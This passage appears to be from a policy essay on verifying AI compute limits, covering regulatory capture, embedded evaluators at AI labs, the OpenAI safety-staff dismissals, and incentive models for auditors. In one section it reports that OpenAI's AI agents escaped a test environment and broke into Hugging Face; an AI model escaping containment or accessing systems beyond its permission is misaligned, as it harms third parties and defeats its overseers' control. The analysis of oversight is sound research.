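Not all of this is capture. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted the one who stood trial. If the FAA would have acted had it known the truth, that failure was due more to bad evidence than to capture. A dispute over the rudder cables is stronger evidence of capture. FAA specialists wanted the cables better protected against debris from a failing engine, and the House committee found that FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own experts. The managers had the relevant facts, so concealment cannot explain their decision, although a sincere engineering judgement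 might.

However, a committee of experts appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was basically sound and that the FAA should improve it, not abandon it. Aviation had also had a very good safety record for years under delegation. The case therefore shows that a dependent verifier can fail badly even when it has strong legal powers and works in a mature field, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

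### Evidence from AI policy

Research on capture in AI has mostly looked at how companies influence the writing of rules. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States. Fifteen described companies setting the policy agenda, and nine described them managing information. These opinions predate the present laws. They show which channels of influence worried the experts, but not whether companies had changed any particular decision.

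Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of information capture in public comments from 40 federal proceedings on AI. They left out comments under two pages and used language models to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. At equal length, comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from companies. This is the opposite of what one would expect if companies were winning through better documentation.

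Tran and colleagues also expected companies to cite their own work more often than other commenters cited theirs, but found no reliable difference. However, 38 organisations of various kinds accounted for 55% of all self-citations, so the risk may lie more with a few very active commenters than with industry as a whole.

The study is a weaker test of Wagner's theory than it looks. She was concerned with volume, which a comparison at equal length removes. The researchers also excluded appended reports, where a company might put a mass of technical material, and did not measure whether the comments changed any rule. Universities and campaign groups can also rebut public comments, but they could not see the job logs that a compute auditor would receive.

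### What embedded evaluators have agreed to

Outside evaluators working inside AI companies are in a position closer to a compute verifier's. When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, he pledged to admit them to Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same. The evaluators have only the access that each company grants. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners, though bank examiners work for public agencies that can enter a bank without its consent.

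CNBC (2026) reported that Anthropic will embed staff from Faculty, an AI business that Accenture owns, and pay for their work directly. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no settled way to fund such work and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. It thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

Anthropic has also said it is giving employee-like access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and what risks they pose. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access and tokens, which in effect let it use their models for free.

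Four METR researchers worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded in November that AI development at the company was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it said could help competitors. During the project, it also offered a job to one of the report's co-authors, who declined. METR has since changed its rules so that anyone in that situation must withdraw from the work.

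This is clear evidence of dependence, but it is much harder to say whether it amounts to capture. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, and outsiders can't tell whether the hidden data support the conclusion. It also isn't obvious which conclusion the company would have preferred, since a finding of rapid acceleration might attract investors but might also attract regulators. A critic who doesn't know which conclusion Anthropic preferred can't show that METR leaned toward it.

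On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. METR, for example, will set its own priorities, but only for one selected training run and within the agreed access. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which looks to Mowshowitz a lot like contract work.

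Apollo has published its terms in more detail. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and produce two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

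The right to report a refusal is valuable because readers at least learn that something is missing. But the rule on conversations would be a serious constraint in a compute audit. If an engineer told the auditor that a "safety" project was really preparation for the next model, the auditor couldn't publish this without the firm's confirmation or separate proof, and most of that proof would be in the firm's systems.

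Other critics worry about who funds the nonprofits. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that issued an open letter on how embedded evaluators should work. He objects that many of these organisations share personnel and have grown with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much of the work on AI risk. Some of their leaders also used to work with AI companies.

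Donors who fear AI would probably push an evaluator towards harsher findings. Their influence could bias the results, though it would not be capture by industry in Carpenter and Moss's sense. A second evaluator may therefore be a poor check on the first if both have the same funders and advisers.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on employees at the firm who are willing to explain things to it. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's own investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact.

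OpenAI said that all three had violated its policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the details or connect the dismissals to METR (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). In a public statement on 9 October, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

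The employees gave a different account. Korbak wrote in a post, which The Indian Express reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the reason for his firing was the way he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

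The third employee, Jasmine Wang, did not link her dismissal to evaluators in the same way. She said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.

OpenAI has not published the evidence that would settle the dispute. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee might break a confidentiality rule while helping an evaluator. In their joint letter, the three feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. That has not happened, as the November agreements include METR. The three also warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and the agreements do little to address that fear. A firm could give an evaluator all the access its contract promises while its engineers became too cautious to say anything useful.

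### From safety practices to compute

None of these episodes involved a compute limit. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to check claims about safety-critical capabilities and protections. Apollo and METR have agreed to examine how models behave and whether monitors catch misbehaviour. Anthropic comes closest with its plan to have embedded evaluators monitor measures like its compute breakdown, but no law yet caps anything in that breakdown.

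A compute auditor would face almost the same access problems as a model evaluator. It would also need logs, code and frank conversations, and the firm would have the same commercial reasons to redact. But its measurements would be easier to check than an evaluator's judgements. Two evaluators can disagree about whether a model is dangerous without either being able to prove the other wrong, whereas the number of GPU-hours a cluster used has a correct answer, and a power bill or a supplier's invoice could expose an auditor who understated it. Capture of a compute verifier is therefore most likely to appear in how it classifies research, where such records are of little help.

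Firms would also have more to lose under a binding limit. A bad safety report may embarrass a company, but a bad compute finding could force it to stop a training run that its next product depends on. Firms' good behaviour under the voluntary arrangements of 2026 is therefore limited evidence of how they would treat a verifier that could stop their training runs.

### Why dependence may do less harm

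Carpenter argues that a rule's agreement with an industry's preferences does not by itself establish capture. A verifier's dependence on the firms it regulates does not establish it either. METR relied on OpenAI's cooperation to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, yet it published a detailed report that, in Korbak's words, "revealed the scale of this incident". Critics of the view that dependent verifiers will be captured can fairly cite this unwelcome report as evidence. One possible answer is that Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so OpenAI had less to gain from a lenient report than a firm with an undiscovered breach would.

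An informed verifier may also be more accurate than an isolated one, even if the informed one is biased. Suppose an outsider's estimates of a firm's capabilities share are typically off by 15 percentage points in either direction, while an embedded auditor's are 4 points too low on average, with a random error of 3 points. The embedded auditor's typical error on any single report is then √(4² + 3²) = 5 points, a third of the outsider's.

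Over a year of 26 reports, however, the outsider can be more accurate. If its errors are independent, the error in its average falls to about 15 ÷ √26 ≈ 3 points, while the embedded auditor's average stays about 4 points too low. But an outsider that misjudges the price of compute will probably make the same mistake every time, so its errors won't average out. The embedded auditor still seems the better choice in most cases, especially if someone can measure and correct its bias.

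An accusation of capture can also be framed so that nothing the verifier does counts against it. A determined critic can call the verifier captured when it clears a firm, and can dismiss a penalty as a show to make later leniency look credible. Carpenter and Moss's standard prevents this by requiring the critic to specify the public interest and produce evidence of the industry's intent and action.

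But their standard may miss real cases. Evidence of intent is likely to be in a firm's internal messages, which a dependent verifier cannot demand and outsiders never see. In the Boeing case, investigators obtained such records only after 346 people had died. A legislature that waits for this level of proof before it reduces a verifier's dependence may wait too long. It seems reasonable to demand strong proof before accusing a particular verifier, and much less before deciding how to set one up. (One way to do so is to make it unprofitable for firm and verifier to hide a breach together.)

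### What would show capture of a compute verifier

A researcher could start with the disputed classifications. If the verifier were unbiased and the cases evenly balanced, it would side with the firm in at least nine out of ten disputes only about 1% of the time. Such a run would justify a closer look but would not prove capture, because the firm might have been right in most of those cases.

To find out, the researcher could remove the firm's name from the files and give them to qualified reviewers who do not depend on the firm. If the reviewers sided with the firm in five cases out of ten and the verifier did so in nine, the quality of the evidence in the files would not explain the difference. Incompetence might explain it, if the verifier accepted whatever it couldn't understand. The researcher could therefore also compare firms, because it would be hard to explain by incompetence alone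 why a verifier applied the same definitions strictly to a company that gave it nothing and generously to one that paid it or hired its staff.

Timing could connect the leniency to the firm's actions. Suppose a firm cut an auditor's access after an adverse ruling, the auditor's next rulings were more favourable, and the firm then restored the access. If internal messages also showed that the firm did this to get favourable rulings, the case would meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. If the auditor kept ruling against the firm at the same rate and the firm still renewed the auditor's contract, that would be good evidence against capture.

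These tests would miss capture by a firm that controls what goes into the files. Independent reviewers would read the same incomplete evidence as the verifier and reach the same wrong answer. Detecting this kind of capture requires a measurement from outside the firm's records, such as how much power its data centres used, and a check on whether the verifier's figures are repeatedly lower than that measurement implies.

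## The case that incentives can make a dependent verifier reliable

A firm that hides compute and an auditor who helps it are both responding to incentives. Economists who work on mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a chosen result, therefore tend to blame an unreliable verifier on a bad contract. They would change the rewards and penalties until honesty is in both parties' interest. The verifier could then keep using the firm's logs and engineers, and perhaps even its money.

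### What makes a firm report truthfully

Suppose a firm can gain *G* by exceeding its compute limit and leaving the excess out of its report. The verifier audits a report with probability *a*, an audit finds the breach with probability *q*, and the firm then pays a fine *F*. If the firm cares only about its average profit, it does best by telling the truth when

a × q × F ≥ G.

This is Becker's expected penalty, with the chance of conviction split into two parts because the verifier chooses how often to audit, but the firm has a lot of influence over what an audit finds.

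If the excess is worth $500 million, the verifier audits a quarter of reports, and an audit finds the breach 80% of the time, the firm has a 20% chance of paying. The fine must then be at least $2.5 billion. If the firm's control of the evidence cuts *q* to 20%, the chance of paying falls to 5% and the fine must be at least $10 billion. (Both fines could be $500 million lower if the regulator also took back what the firm had gained.)

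Mistaken fines make a low *q* even more costly. Suppose 5% of audits of honest firms end in a fine. Honesty then removes only part of the risk of being fined, and the condition becomes a × (q − 0.05) × F ≥ G. With *q* at 80%, the necessary fine rises slightly, to about $2.7 billion. With *q* at 20%, it rises to $13.3 billion, and an honest firm would lose an average of $167 million per report to mistaken fines. If audits of honest and dishonest firms are equally likely to end in a fine, no fine will deter dishonesty.

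The condition also assumes that the firm knows *a* and *q*. A real firm would have to guess, but it could improve its guess by experimenting, for example by mislabelling one small project to see whether anyone notices. In a model by Marinovic and Szydlowski, people who get away with manipulation come to believe their monitor is ineffective, and so manipulate more.

### Why a higher fine may only reduce auditing

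So far the audit rate has been fixed, but a verifier may decide each time whether an audit is worth its cost. Game theorists call this problem the inspection game, and *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) lists arms control among its applications. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) sets out the simplest version, in which an inspector chooses whether to inspect and another player chooses whether to break the rule. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random, so some violations always remain.

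Suppose that exposing a breach is worth $50 million to the verifier, in funding and reputation, and that an audit costs it $2 million. With *q* at 80%, an audit pays for itself only if the firm breaches the limit at least 5% of the time (0.05 × 0.8 × $50 million = $2 million). If the firm breaches less often, the verifier stops auditing. The firm then has no reason to comply, and its breaches make auditing worthwhile again. With a fine of $2.5 billion, neither side gains by changing its behavior when the firm breaches 5% of the time and the verifier audits 25% of reports.

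If the legislature doubles the fine to $5 billion, an audit rate of 12.5% makes the firm indifferent between complying and cheating. The verifier therefore audits half as often and saves money, but the firm still breaches 5% of the time. Cheaper audits or a larger reward for finding a breach would lower that rate. If the firm's control of evidence cut *q* to 20%, the firm would breach 20% of the time, because audits would rarely repay their cost.

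Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, derive the same result for two AI models, one that answers questions and one that decides whether to audit the answers. In equilibrium, how often the first model behaves well depends on the auditor's rewards, and a heavier penalty for bad answers only reduces auditing. They therefore adjusted both models' rewards repeatedly during training, and report up to 52% fewer hallucinations on programming tests. This supports the mathematics of the inspection game but is weak evidence of how companies would behave.

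The result changes if the verifier can commit to an audit rate in advance. Bernhard von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses a game in which the inspector announces a probability of inspection and must keep to it. The inspector announces the same probability as in the equilibrium without commitment, and the other player now complies. In the example, the verifier would still audit 25% of reports, or slightly more to be safe, but the breach rate would fall from 5% to zero.

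A verifier in this position has good reason to break its promise to audit. Every audit costs $2 million and finds nothing, so after a few years its managers will want to spend the money on something else. The firm will comply only if it believes the managers can't skip the audits. A statute could require a minimum number of audits, and someone outside the agency could choose which firms to audit by public lottery.

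### How many audits a regulator must be able to afford

A regulator that can commit to audits must decide how many to pay for. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study a principal who commits to audit probabilities, after which the agents play the equilibrium that is worst for her. They prove that a heavier penalty never makes her worse off. If the fine doubles, she can halve the number of audits without changing any agent's incentive to tell the truth.

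Their results also show that an audit budget can be too small to deter lying. Suppose that a false claim of compliance gains a firm $500 million, the fine is $2.5 billion, and an audit always reveals the truth. If the regulator can afford to audit at most a fifth of all reports, there is an equilibrium in which every firm lies. With 100 reports that all claim compliance, 20 audits give each firm a 20% chance of paying the fine, which is not enough to deter it. Fewer audits would be enough if some firms admitted to exceeding the limit, because the regulator could then concentrate on the others, but it can't count on such admissions when it sets its budget.

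Das and colleagues also found that a regulator gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates to the overall pattern of reports, provided that it pays for each audit rather than working within a fixed budget and that penalties don't rise faster than the gains from lying. This helps because outsiders can more easily check whether a regulator has kept to a fixed schedule. However, their model covers claims for benefits or credit, and assumes so many claimants that no single one affects the overall pattern. That assumption fits a handful of AI developers poorly, because each could affect how thinly the regulator spreads its audits.

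### Confession and silence

The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), add an option for firms that have already broken the rule. A regulator can charge a firm that confesses slightly less than it would expect to pay if it stayed silent. Suppose the fine is $3 billion and the chance of paying it is 20%, so a silent firm expects to pay $600 million. If confessing costs $550 million, a firm in breach saves money on average by confessing. A firm that would gain $500 million by exceeding the limit still has no reason to do so, because even confessing would cost it more than that.

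The regulator no longer has to investigate firms that confess, and it learns about breaches sooner. This would be especially useful for accidental breaches, such as when a firm discovers that a team has been mislabelling its experiments for months. But the offer works only if staying silent is risky. If *q* is 20%, a silent firm expects to lose $150 million. Confession would have to cost less than that for any firm to choose it, and a firm could then breach the limit, confess, and keep at least $350 million.

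In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts ask how far a decision maker can rely on people who want to influence her decision. They assume these people can withhold facts but can't make false claims, because she can verify what they present. If she knows what they want and what they could have shown her, she can assume that anything they withheld would hurt their case.

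If a firm may use at most 15% of its compute for capabilities research and can prove that it uses 12%, it will do so, because the verifier would otherwise assume it is over the cap. A firm at 14% will do the same. Only firms above 15% then have anything to gain by staying silent, so the verifier can treat silence as an admission of being over the cap.

This reasoning works only if firms can prove their claims and the verifier knows what they should have shown. A firm might be able to prove what a particular chip did last week, but it can hardly prove that it owns no other chips, so the verifier needs a list of chips from another source. If suppliers' records list 500,000 chips and the firm documents the work of 450,000, the verifier can count the other 50,000 as capabilities research, which adds ten percentage points to the firm's share.

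A firm's failure to provide evidence is also a poor sign of guilt when the firm has innocent reasons for it. A developer might refuse to show an auditor its best training code because the code is valuable, and it cannot show customers' text that it never kept. Before a regulator could treat such failures as breaches, it would have to give firms a safe way to disclose the evidence.

Milgrom and Roberts also find that competition between interested parties can help a less informed decision maker. A rival developer would be glad to point out what a firm left out of its report, but it can't see the firm's logs.

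### What a verifier must gain by exposing a breach

All of this assumes that a verifier will report any breach it finds. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) explains when it might not. In his three-level model, an agent does work for a principal, and a supervisor sees evidence about the agent's effort that the principal can't see. For compute limits, the government would be the principal, the verifier the supervisor, and the firm the agent.

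If the principal can see every payment among the three, Tirole's solution is for her to pay the supervisor the same salary whatever he reports. He then has no reason to lie, and she can reward or punish the agent as if she had seen the evidence herself.

The solution fails if the agent can secretly reward the supervisor. Tirole gives the example of a production engineer who inspects a sample of a worker's pieces for faults. The principal would like to cut the worker's pay when the engineer finds many faults. But the worker and the engineer do better if the engineer reports few faults and they share the pay the worker would have lost. If the principal learns nothing else about quality, the engineer is useless to her, whatever she pays him. He becomes useful again if she can later observe a result related to quality, because she can tie his pay to it. Similarly, a compute auditor becomes more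 useful if some outside record, such as a power bill, may later show whether its report was right.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole applied this approach to regulatory capture in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). They assume that an agency may find proof of something a firm wants to hide, and that the agency can suppress the proof but can't invent it. The agency will then be honest only if its reward for producing the proof is at least as large as what the firm can profitably offer for silence. The government can either increase the reward or reduce what the firm is able and willing to offer.

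The offer doesn't have to be a bribe, and Tirole expected most hidden transfers to take a form other than money. Suppose an auditor earns $20 million a year from a developer, of which $6 million is profit. If the auditor reports a breach, it will lose the contract. If it doesn't, it can expect ten more years of audits, plus $30 million a year of consulting work, which adds $9 million a year in profit. At a discount rate of 10%, the combined profit of $15 million a year for ten years is worth about $92 million today. The auditor can understand this without anyone mentioning the breach, and every contract could be legal.

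The reward for proving the breach must therefore be at least $92 million. A government could fund this by giving the auditor 4% of a $2.5 billion fine, or $100 million. But this is enough only if the firm can't offer much more without arousing suspicion. The firm would save $2.5 billion if the auditor kept quiet, so if it could secretly transfer any amount at no extra cost, the reward would have to be close to the whole fine to outweigh a bribe. Consulting contracts are also a cheap way to buy silence, since a firm that needs consultants anyway loses little by hiring its auditor.

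This conflicts with the penalty condition. When the firm controls more of the evidence, the fine must rise from $2.5 billion to $10 billion to deter a breach, but the larger fine also makes the firm try harder to keep its auditor quiet. Weak evidence therefore makes both the firm and the verifier harder to keep honest.

Limiting what the firm can offer is probably cheaper than outbidding it. If the law barred auditors from selling other services to the firms they audit and limited them to two years with each firm, the auditor above could lose at most two years of audit profit, about $10 million. Tirole argues that long relationships make collusion easier, which he sees as a reason organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants around. But each new compute auditor has to learn the firm's code and systems from scratch, and may depend more on the firm's engineers while doing so.

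A large reward can also tempt an auditor to accuse an innocent firm. Laffont and Tirole avoid this by assuming that the auditor can't invent evidence. This is reasonable for invoices and sealed meters, but much less reasonable for a judgement that a "safety" project was really capabilities research. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, in *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, extend the theory to soft information, which an auditor can't prove. They find that the best contract has the same form as in a simple model with provable evidence, but the cost of colluding now depends on the amount at stake and the accuracy of the supervision. The approach can therefore still work in principle with soft evidence, though a regulator would find it harder to calculate the right reward.

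An auditor might also agree not to inspect. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model by letting the agent pay the supervisor to stop monitoring. It shows that the principal can ignore the problem if monitoring is cheap and likely to produce information. Counting chips may meet both conditions, but reading research code is slow and often inconclusive.

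### Testing the verifier

An auditor who is merely lazy creates a different problem, because nobody can tell whether a clean report came from careful work or from none. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) gives the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who pays Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, he will always report one, and if she pays it for finding none, he never will. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but also no reason to count the money.

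In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights, she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob can't tell which answer will earn his wage unless he counts the money.

Similar tests are common. The US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on the screens that baggage inspectors watch, and investigators from the Government Accountability Office have smuggled nuclear material across the border to test patrols. Secrecy matters in both cases because inspectors who don't know which item is the test have to check them all.

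A regulator could use the same idea to test whether an auditor reads project files. Suppose that reading a file properly costs the auditor $10,000, a tenth of the files are tests, and half of the tests contain capabilities work labelled as safety research. The regulator pays only for correct answers on the tests. An auditor who guesses would get half right, so reading the files pays only if each correct answer earns at least $200,000. If only one file in a hundred is a test, each correct answer must earn at least $2 million. At these minimum rates, the regulator pays an auditor who reads every file an average of $20,000 per file in both cases, but the auditor's income is much less predictable when tests are rarer. Rahman acknowledges that his contract can require arbitrarily large payments as tests become rarer, and that real payments may be capped.

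A more serious obstacle for compute audits is that the regulator doesn't control the developer's logs. It would normally need the developer's help to plant a false project in them, and the developer could then tell the auditor which files were tests. Rahman notes that his contract is not robust to this kind of collusion. He adds that keeping the secret is still an equilibrium, but that is little reassurance when the firm would prefer a careless auditor.

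Tests that use outside records avoid this problem. For example, a regulator could ask a chip supplier to send the auditor delivery records that list 5,000 chips the firm never received. An auditor who compares those records with the firm's list should report the difference, and the firm wouldn't know about the test. This would show whether the auditor checks for undeclared chips, but not whether the auditor can recognise mislabelled research.

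### Second verifiers and whistleblowers

A second auditor makes silence more expensive for the firm to buy. If two auditors have the same evidence and the government rewards whichever one produces it, the firm has to satisfy both. Suppose the firm can still offer only $92 million in plausible contracts. If it splits them evenly, each auditor gets $46 million, so a $50 million reward would be enough to make each prefer to report. Each auditor also risks having to explain its own clean report if the other produces the evidence first.

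The advantage disappears if the auditors agree to share the firm's business and both stay quiet. It is also smaller if both examine the same incomplete records, or if one audits chips and power while the other audits code, because the firm may then need to win over only one auditor to hide a particular breach.

The firm's engineers could also act as verifiers, since some of them will know things that no auditor sees. The government could offer them a share of any fine and protection from dismissal. But an engineer who fears retaliation has to consider whether the firm could work out who complained.

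Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, model this problem with a principal, an agent who may be corrupt, and one person who knows whether the agent is corrupt. If that person always told the truth, the principal should respond strongly to his reports. But a strong response also makes retaliation easier. If the regulator inspects only after a complaint, the firm can infer from any inspection that someone complained.

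Random audits can help hide who complained, because the firm can't be sure that a complaint prompted the inspection. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has complained about a given firm, and the regulator inspects every firm that draws a complaint and a random quarter of the rest. The chance that a complaint prompted a given inspection is then 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25), or about 31%. This gives an engineer who complains some cover, though perhaps not enough if only three people know about a hidden cluster. Protecting such engineers is another reason for a regulator to continue random audits that find nothing.

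### Paying private regulators

Two further models address AI regulation directly. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), written before the EU's AI Act took effect, studies a proposal in which governments set AI safety targets and companies must hire private regulators to show that they meet those targets. A private regulator can invest in good detection methods or save the money, and companies see which it has done before they decide how safe to be.

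Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay these regulators. Under a bounty, a regulator earns money only when it catches an unsafe company. This fails because companies behave safely when they see a good regulator, so the regulator catches no one and can't recover its investment. It then stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again. Under the alternative, which they call vigilant incentives, the government pays the regulator unless the government discovers that the regulator missed an unsafe company. A good regulator can then earn money by deterring unsafe behaviour.

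In the main example, a good regulator costs one unit more than a bad one, and a bad one never detects anything. The vigilant payment must be more than one unit, and the example sets it at 1.2. If a bad regulator caught each unsafe company half the time, the minimum payment would rise by a third, because it would lose its pay less often.

This is compatible with Laffont and Tirole's reward for proof, even though that reward is a kind of bounty. They want an agency to reveal evidence it already has, whereas Bova and colleagues want a regulator to invest in finding evidence. A government could combine the two by paying an auditor a regular fee that it loses for missing a breach, plus a reward for proving one. Relying on the fee alone to prevent collusion would be expensive. If the government has a 30% chance of discovering that an auditor hid a breach, the auditor must stand to lose about $307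 million before it will turn down contracts worth $92 million.

The vigilant scheme therefore requires a government that can sometimes find breaches on its own. Bova and colleagues acknowledge this, and they leave collusion and capture to future work. They also assume 50 companies and 50 regulators that gradually copy their most successful peers, which is quite different from a market with five or six large developers and a few specialised auditors.

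### Rules that a firm can pass by mixing

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask when a regulator can make non-compliant providers choose to stay out of the market. In their scheme, a provider pays an entry fee and picks a licence that sets how much it can earn based on evidence about how its system performs. The regulator designs the licences so that a non-compliant provider can't expect to recover its fee, while a compliant one can find a licence worth having.

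They prove that this is possible if and only if the set of non-compliant evidence distributions is closed and convex. Roughly, any mixture of two ways of breaking the rule must also break the rule. Otherwise, a provider can switch between two bad systems at random and produce evidence that looks acceptable overall. In one simulation, a provider mixed three forbidden patterns of results, and a regulator that tested for each pattern separately gave it a licence.

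A single cap on a share of compute passes this test, because the average of two shares above 15% is also above 15%, but a set of several requirements often fails it. Suppose a law caps capabilities research at 15% of compute and requires at least 10% for safety research. In one period, a firm uses 20% for capabilities and 20% for safety, which breaks the cap. In the next, it uses 10% for capabilities and 2% for safety, which breaks the safety minimum. Its averages are 15% and 11%, so an auditor who looks only at the total for both periods will find that it complied. The regulator could prevent this by checking each period separately, but random errors in individual reports would then matter more.

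Singh and colleagues assume that providers are rational, know whether they comply, and can't falsify the evidence. The last assumption is plausible in their setting, where a regulator tests a service from outside. For compute limits, it leaves out much of the problem, because the firm produces most of the evidence about its own chips. Their theorem is more useful for finding rules that would fail even with honest data.

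### When the answer is yes

On this theory, a verifier that depends on the firm can still be reliable if it has some evidence the firm can't control, the firm can pay the necessary penalty, the verifier will keep auditing, and the two can't profit by colluding. No one has tested these models on a compute limit, so the numbers show only how demanding each condition is.

Evidence outside the firm's control matters most, because the penalty and the verifier's reward both depend on it. If every record comes from the firm, it may be able to reduce *q* almost to zero, and then no fine is large enough. But the outside evidence doesn't have to be very good. A sealed meter that exposed only 30% of breaches would keep *q* at 30% however skilfully the firm edited its logs. If a quarter of reports were audited, a fine of $6.7 billion would then deter a breach worth $500 million. Whether such meters can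 work is a technical question, and they would help more with finding undeclared chips than with deciding whether an experiment was safety research.

A fine larger than a firm can pay adds no deterrence. If a developer would go bankrupt after paying $2 billion, the chance of paying must be at least 25% to deter the same breach. The verifier can achieve this by auditing about 31% of reports if *q* is 80%, but even auditing every report is not enough if *q* is 20%. The regulator could instead suspend the firm's right to train models, which hurts even a firm with no cash. But the $500 million gain assumed in these examples may be far too low. If a breach could win a lead worth $50 billion, a 20% chance of paying would require a fine of $250 billion, which few firms could pay.

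Outsiders may not be able to judge an audit's findings, but they can count audits, so it is easier for them to check whether a verifier has kept its promise to audit. A legislature could publish the required number and fund that many audits several years ahead. Basu's point about officials' motives also applies to governments. Mechanism designers usually assume a principal who wants the truth, but a government that saw its leading developer as a national asset might prefer not to know whether that developer had exceeded the limits. Incentives for the verifier don't solve this problem unless a court, a rival state or the public can put pressure on the government.

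The hardest condition to confirm is that collusion is unprofitable for each person who could suppress a finding. A reward of $100 million to an audit company may not influence the reviewer who reads the code. If she hopes for a job at the developer that pays $500,000 a year more, four years there would be worth up to $2 million to her. Her employer would have to share the reward with her, or the law would have to bar her from taking the job for several years. Such a bar might discourage qualified people from becoming auditors, because many of them would come from the developers and expect to go back.

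## How much can be checked without trusting the firm

A reviewer who hopes for a job at the developer has less room to be lenient if someone can check her finding against a record the developer never handled. Such records would also weaken two of the pessimistic arguments. Compute limits seem likely to fail as law mainly because outsiders can't see breaches, and a dependent verifier seems likely to be captured partly because it has only the firm's evidence.

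*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, divides the verifier's task into checking declared compute and ruling out undeclared compute, much as Lifland does for compute reports. Undeclared compute can be in a known data centre or an undiscovered one. Outsiders can do quite a lot to find chips and buildings, but they usually have to get inside to learn what the chips are doing.

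### Chip makers' records

A register of AI chips could begin at the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that few companies would have to take part. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, a firm would struggle to build up a hidden stock. The verifier would then only need to search for chips sold before the tracking began.

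That search would be large. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace many of these too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

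Even an incomplete register of chip owners would help a regulator that can't tell when a firm has failed to report a training run. With a list of every company that owns at least 10,000 chips, the regulator would know whom to question.

However, chip makers are not entirely neutral. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, which also uses many of its chips. Google designs its own AI chips and trains its own models, so its chip records come from a regulated firm. The verifier would want a count of Google's chips from the factory that makes them.

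### Cloud providers as verifiers

When a developer rents chips, its cloud provider records how many are used and for how long in order to bill for them. The provider also runs the building, so it can measure power use and the volume of network traffic without opening the customer's files. An August 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, describes a hypothetical US–China agreement under which national law would require cloud providers, as well as developers, to keep tamper-evident records.

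Records from compute providers could reveal that a firm left a rented cluster out of its compute report, but they wouldn't show whether a job was safety research or preparation for the next model. A firm could also divide its work among several providers so that none of them sees an unusually large job, so the regulator would have to combine their records.

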